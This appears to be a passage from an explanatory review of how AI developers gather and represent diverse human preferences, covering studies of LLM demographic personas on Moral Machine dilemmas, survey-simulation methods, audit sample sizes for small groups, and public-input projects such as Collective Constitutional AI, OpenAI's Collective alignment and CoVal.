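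The choice of judge may also matter, because GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to the one liberal and white participants used. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show that Black participants would have found the models trained on their ratings less emotionally aware.

The experiment also didn't compare models trained on two random halves of the raters. Individuals disagree so much that any two sets of raters could produce somewhat different models. Repeating the training on seven models doesn't remove this uncertainty, because all seven were trained on the same people's ratings. The sample included only 138 Black participants, so the racial difference in particular may partly reflect which individuals took part.

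### Do models exaggerate group differences?

If a language model could answer as a typical woman or a typical conservative, developers might consult simulated groups instead of recruiting real people. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 10,000 written dilemmas. The researchers assigned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 fourteen personas in seven opposing pairs, such as man and woman or conservative and progressive. They calculated the nine Moral Machine preferences for each persona and compared them with those of the matching human group.

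The researchers measured how far apart two personas were by the Euclidean distance between their nine average marginal component effects. Among people, age and gender produced the largest distances, and political views made little difference. Among the models, political personas produced especially large distances. For GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. If that distance came entirely from one preference, the two personas would differ by 24 percentage points in how often they chose the same kind of victim.

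GPT-4o favoured people of higher status when given a conservative persona and people of lower status when given a progressive one. No human group in the Moral Machine showed this kind of reversal. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, about a fifth of the preferences across all personas were the opposite of people's. These models exaggerated political differences, though all three are old and newer ones may behave differently.

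A model could exaggerate the difference between groups even if it correctly predicted which way each one leaned. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of progressives would spare the person of higher status. A model that always gives a group's most common answer would spare that person every time when answering as a conservative and never when answering as a progressive, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

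Some evidence suggests that training encourages this kind of error. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, including the Moral Machine's, and asked 45 models to predict how often people chose each option. On a scale where 100 is perfect, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions by up to 40 points when people nearly all agreed, but made them worse when opinion was most divided.

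### Does naming a group improve the match?

In Kim and colleagues' study, giving models personas did not reliably bring them closer to people. Models with a persona matched the corresponding human group more closely than models without one matched people in general for six of 14 personas with GPT-4o, seven with Llama 2 and 13 with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's improvement may have little to do with knowledge of the groups. Both opposing personas improved the match in six of the seven pairs, so the improvement may have come from telling the model to play any person at all.

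Hu and colleagues tested how well five of the strongest models predicted particular groups' answers to survey questions. They chose questions that groups answered differently. All five models were less accurate for groups than for the whole population, by 1.3 to 4.6 points on the 100-point scale. Accuracy fell most for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and political views (5.0), and least for age (1.5) and gender (1.2). These results show that groups are harder to predict, but not whether the models exaggerated or understated the differences between them. They also don't show that the group label was useless, because predictions made without it might have been even less accurate for the group.

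Grouping worked better in a method that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, designed to estimate how a country's people would answer a survey question:

1. A language model picks the traits relevant to the question from education, religion and ethnicity, and adds age and gender.
2. The method lists the combinations of these traits, such as older religious women with a degree, and drops implausible ones.
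3. A model writes several different viewpoints for each combination and predicts the answers that someone with each viewpoint would give.
4. The method averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested the method on 28,763 combinations of country and question. Its predictions were 8 to 26% closer to real answers than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. Removing the demographic groups while keeping varied viewpoints usually made the predictions worse. But on the full set of questions, reducing each group to one viewpoint worsened them more than removing the groups did, for all four models tested.

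Wu and colleagues also checked the predictions for individual groups against survey records, which covered about 79% of the groups. Using several viewpoints per group instead of one reduced the error by 30%. Assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike, such as all older religious women, therefore makes predictions about that group less accurate.

Giving every simulated group equal weight produced slightly better national estimates overall than weighting groups by their share of the population. Population weighting should have worked best if the method predicted each group well, so this result suggests that the simulations are not very accurate. Predictions also tended to be worse for larger groups. Simulating groups may help partly because it leads the model to draw on a wider range of opinions.

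Neither team recommends replacing people with simulations. Wu and colleagues write that their estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities. Hu and colleagues warn that relying on simulations could deprive marginalised communities of opportunities to shape decisions directly. That objection would hold even if the simulations were perfect, because predicting people's views doesn't give them a say in the decision.

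### Using labels to check who took part

Wu and Bodhwani propose a more limited role for demographic labels. Developers can use them to define whose views they want to represent and to check whether those people took part, without assuming that everyone in a group shares one view. To learn what people prefer, developers should rely on their choices and ratings.

Wu and Bodhwani propose testing a persona by comparing the model's answers with and without it against the group's real answers. Suppose 55% of women choose an option, and a model predicts 50% without a persona but 80% when told to answer as a woman. The persona moved the prediction in the right direction but increased the error from 5 percentage points to 25. They also recommend testing questions on which groups agree, because a model that predicts a difference there is probably relying on a stereotype.

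An audit needs enough people from each group, and quotas that match the population may not provide them. Suppose 80% of 1,000 participants approve of a chatbot's answers, and the developer wants to know whether a group that makes up 2% of the population approves less. A sample that matches the population would include only 20 members of the group, so the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 25 points. If the developer instead recruits 200 members and 800 other people, the audit has the same chance of detecting a gap of about nine points. The developer can then reweight the sample to match the population when calculating the overall approval rate.

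A developer can satisfy much of both arguments by recruiting enough people from each group to hear their objections, while training on individuals' judgments and never assigning a user the average opinion of people who share her age and sex. The developer still has to decide which groups to recruit, and can't oversample every combination of traits. Groups that a decision could harm have a particularly strong claim to be included, even if earlier surveys found that they answer like everyone else.

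### What developers have done

Developers have begun to consult the public about the written rules that guide their models. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model learns from a list of principles. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement. Collective Constitutional AI, which Saffron Huang, Deep Ganguli and others published in 2024, used public input to align a model. But Wu and Bodhwani caution that a collective constitution can be valuable without representing the full range of opinion.

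OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained the choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

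The post reports the 80% as an average over all participants, and its text does not break the figure down by group. An average of 80% could mean that every group agreed 80% of the time, or that one group making up four fifths of participants agreed 85% of the time and everyone else 60%. OpenAI writes that this round focused on preferences participants shared, and leaves cultural divides for future research. Participants also had to read English, so balancing them by age and sex could not have made them representative of countries where most people don't read English.

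The consultation gave participants limited power. OpenAI chose the prompts, and its staff decided which proposed changes to adopt, defer or reject. A more demographically balanced group of participants would not have changed that. The researchers did not check the final proposals with participants, and OpenAI acknowledges that its partly automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

The next project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), put more emphasis on reasons by releasing the same participants' criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary unless the user requested it, while another was to include relevant Islamic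 context. A ranking of answers alone would not have revealed that conflict.

The researchers then tested whether these reasons could predict new choices. They recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Both returning and new participants preferred the answer that better satisfied the criteria in slightly more than 60% of comparisons. This was better than chance but left many individual choices unexplained. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the criteria correctly predicted about 75% of comparisons.

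A majority can still dominate when a dataset includes people's reasons. CoVal has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a shorter one, which keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. Community Alignment, the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, also includes explanations from some participants. Developers could use either dataset to study disagreement instead of obscuring it with averages.

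*Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment. The company's 2025 post raises the possibility of several default behaviours that reflect different value systems.
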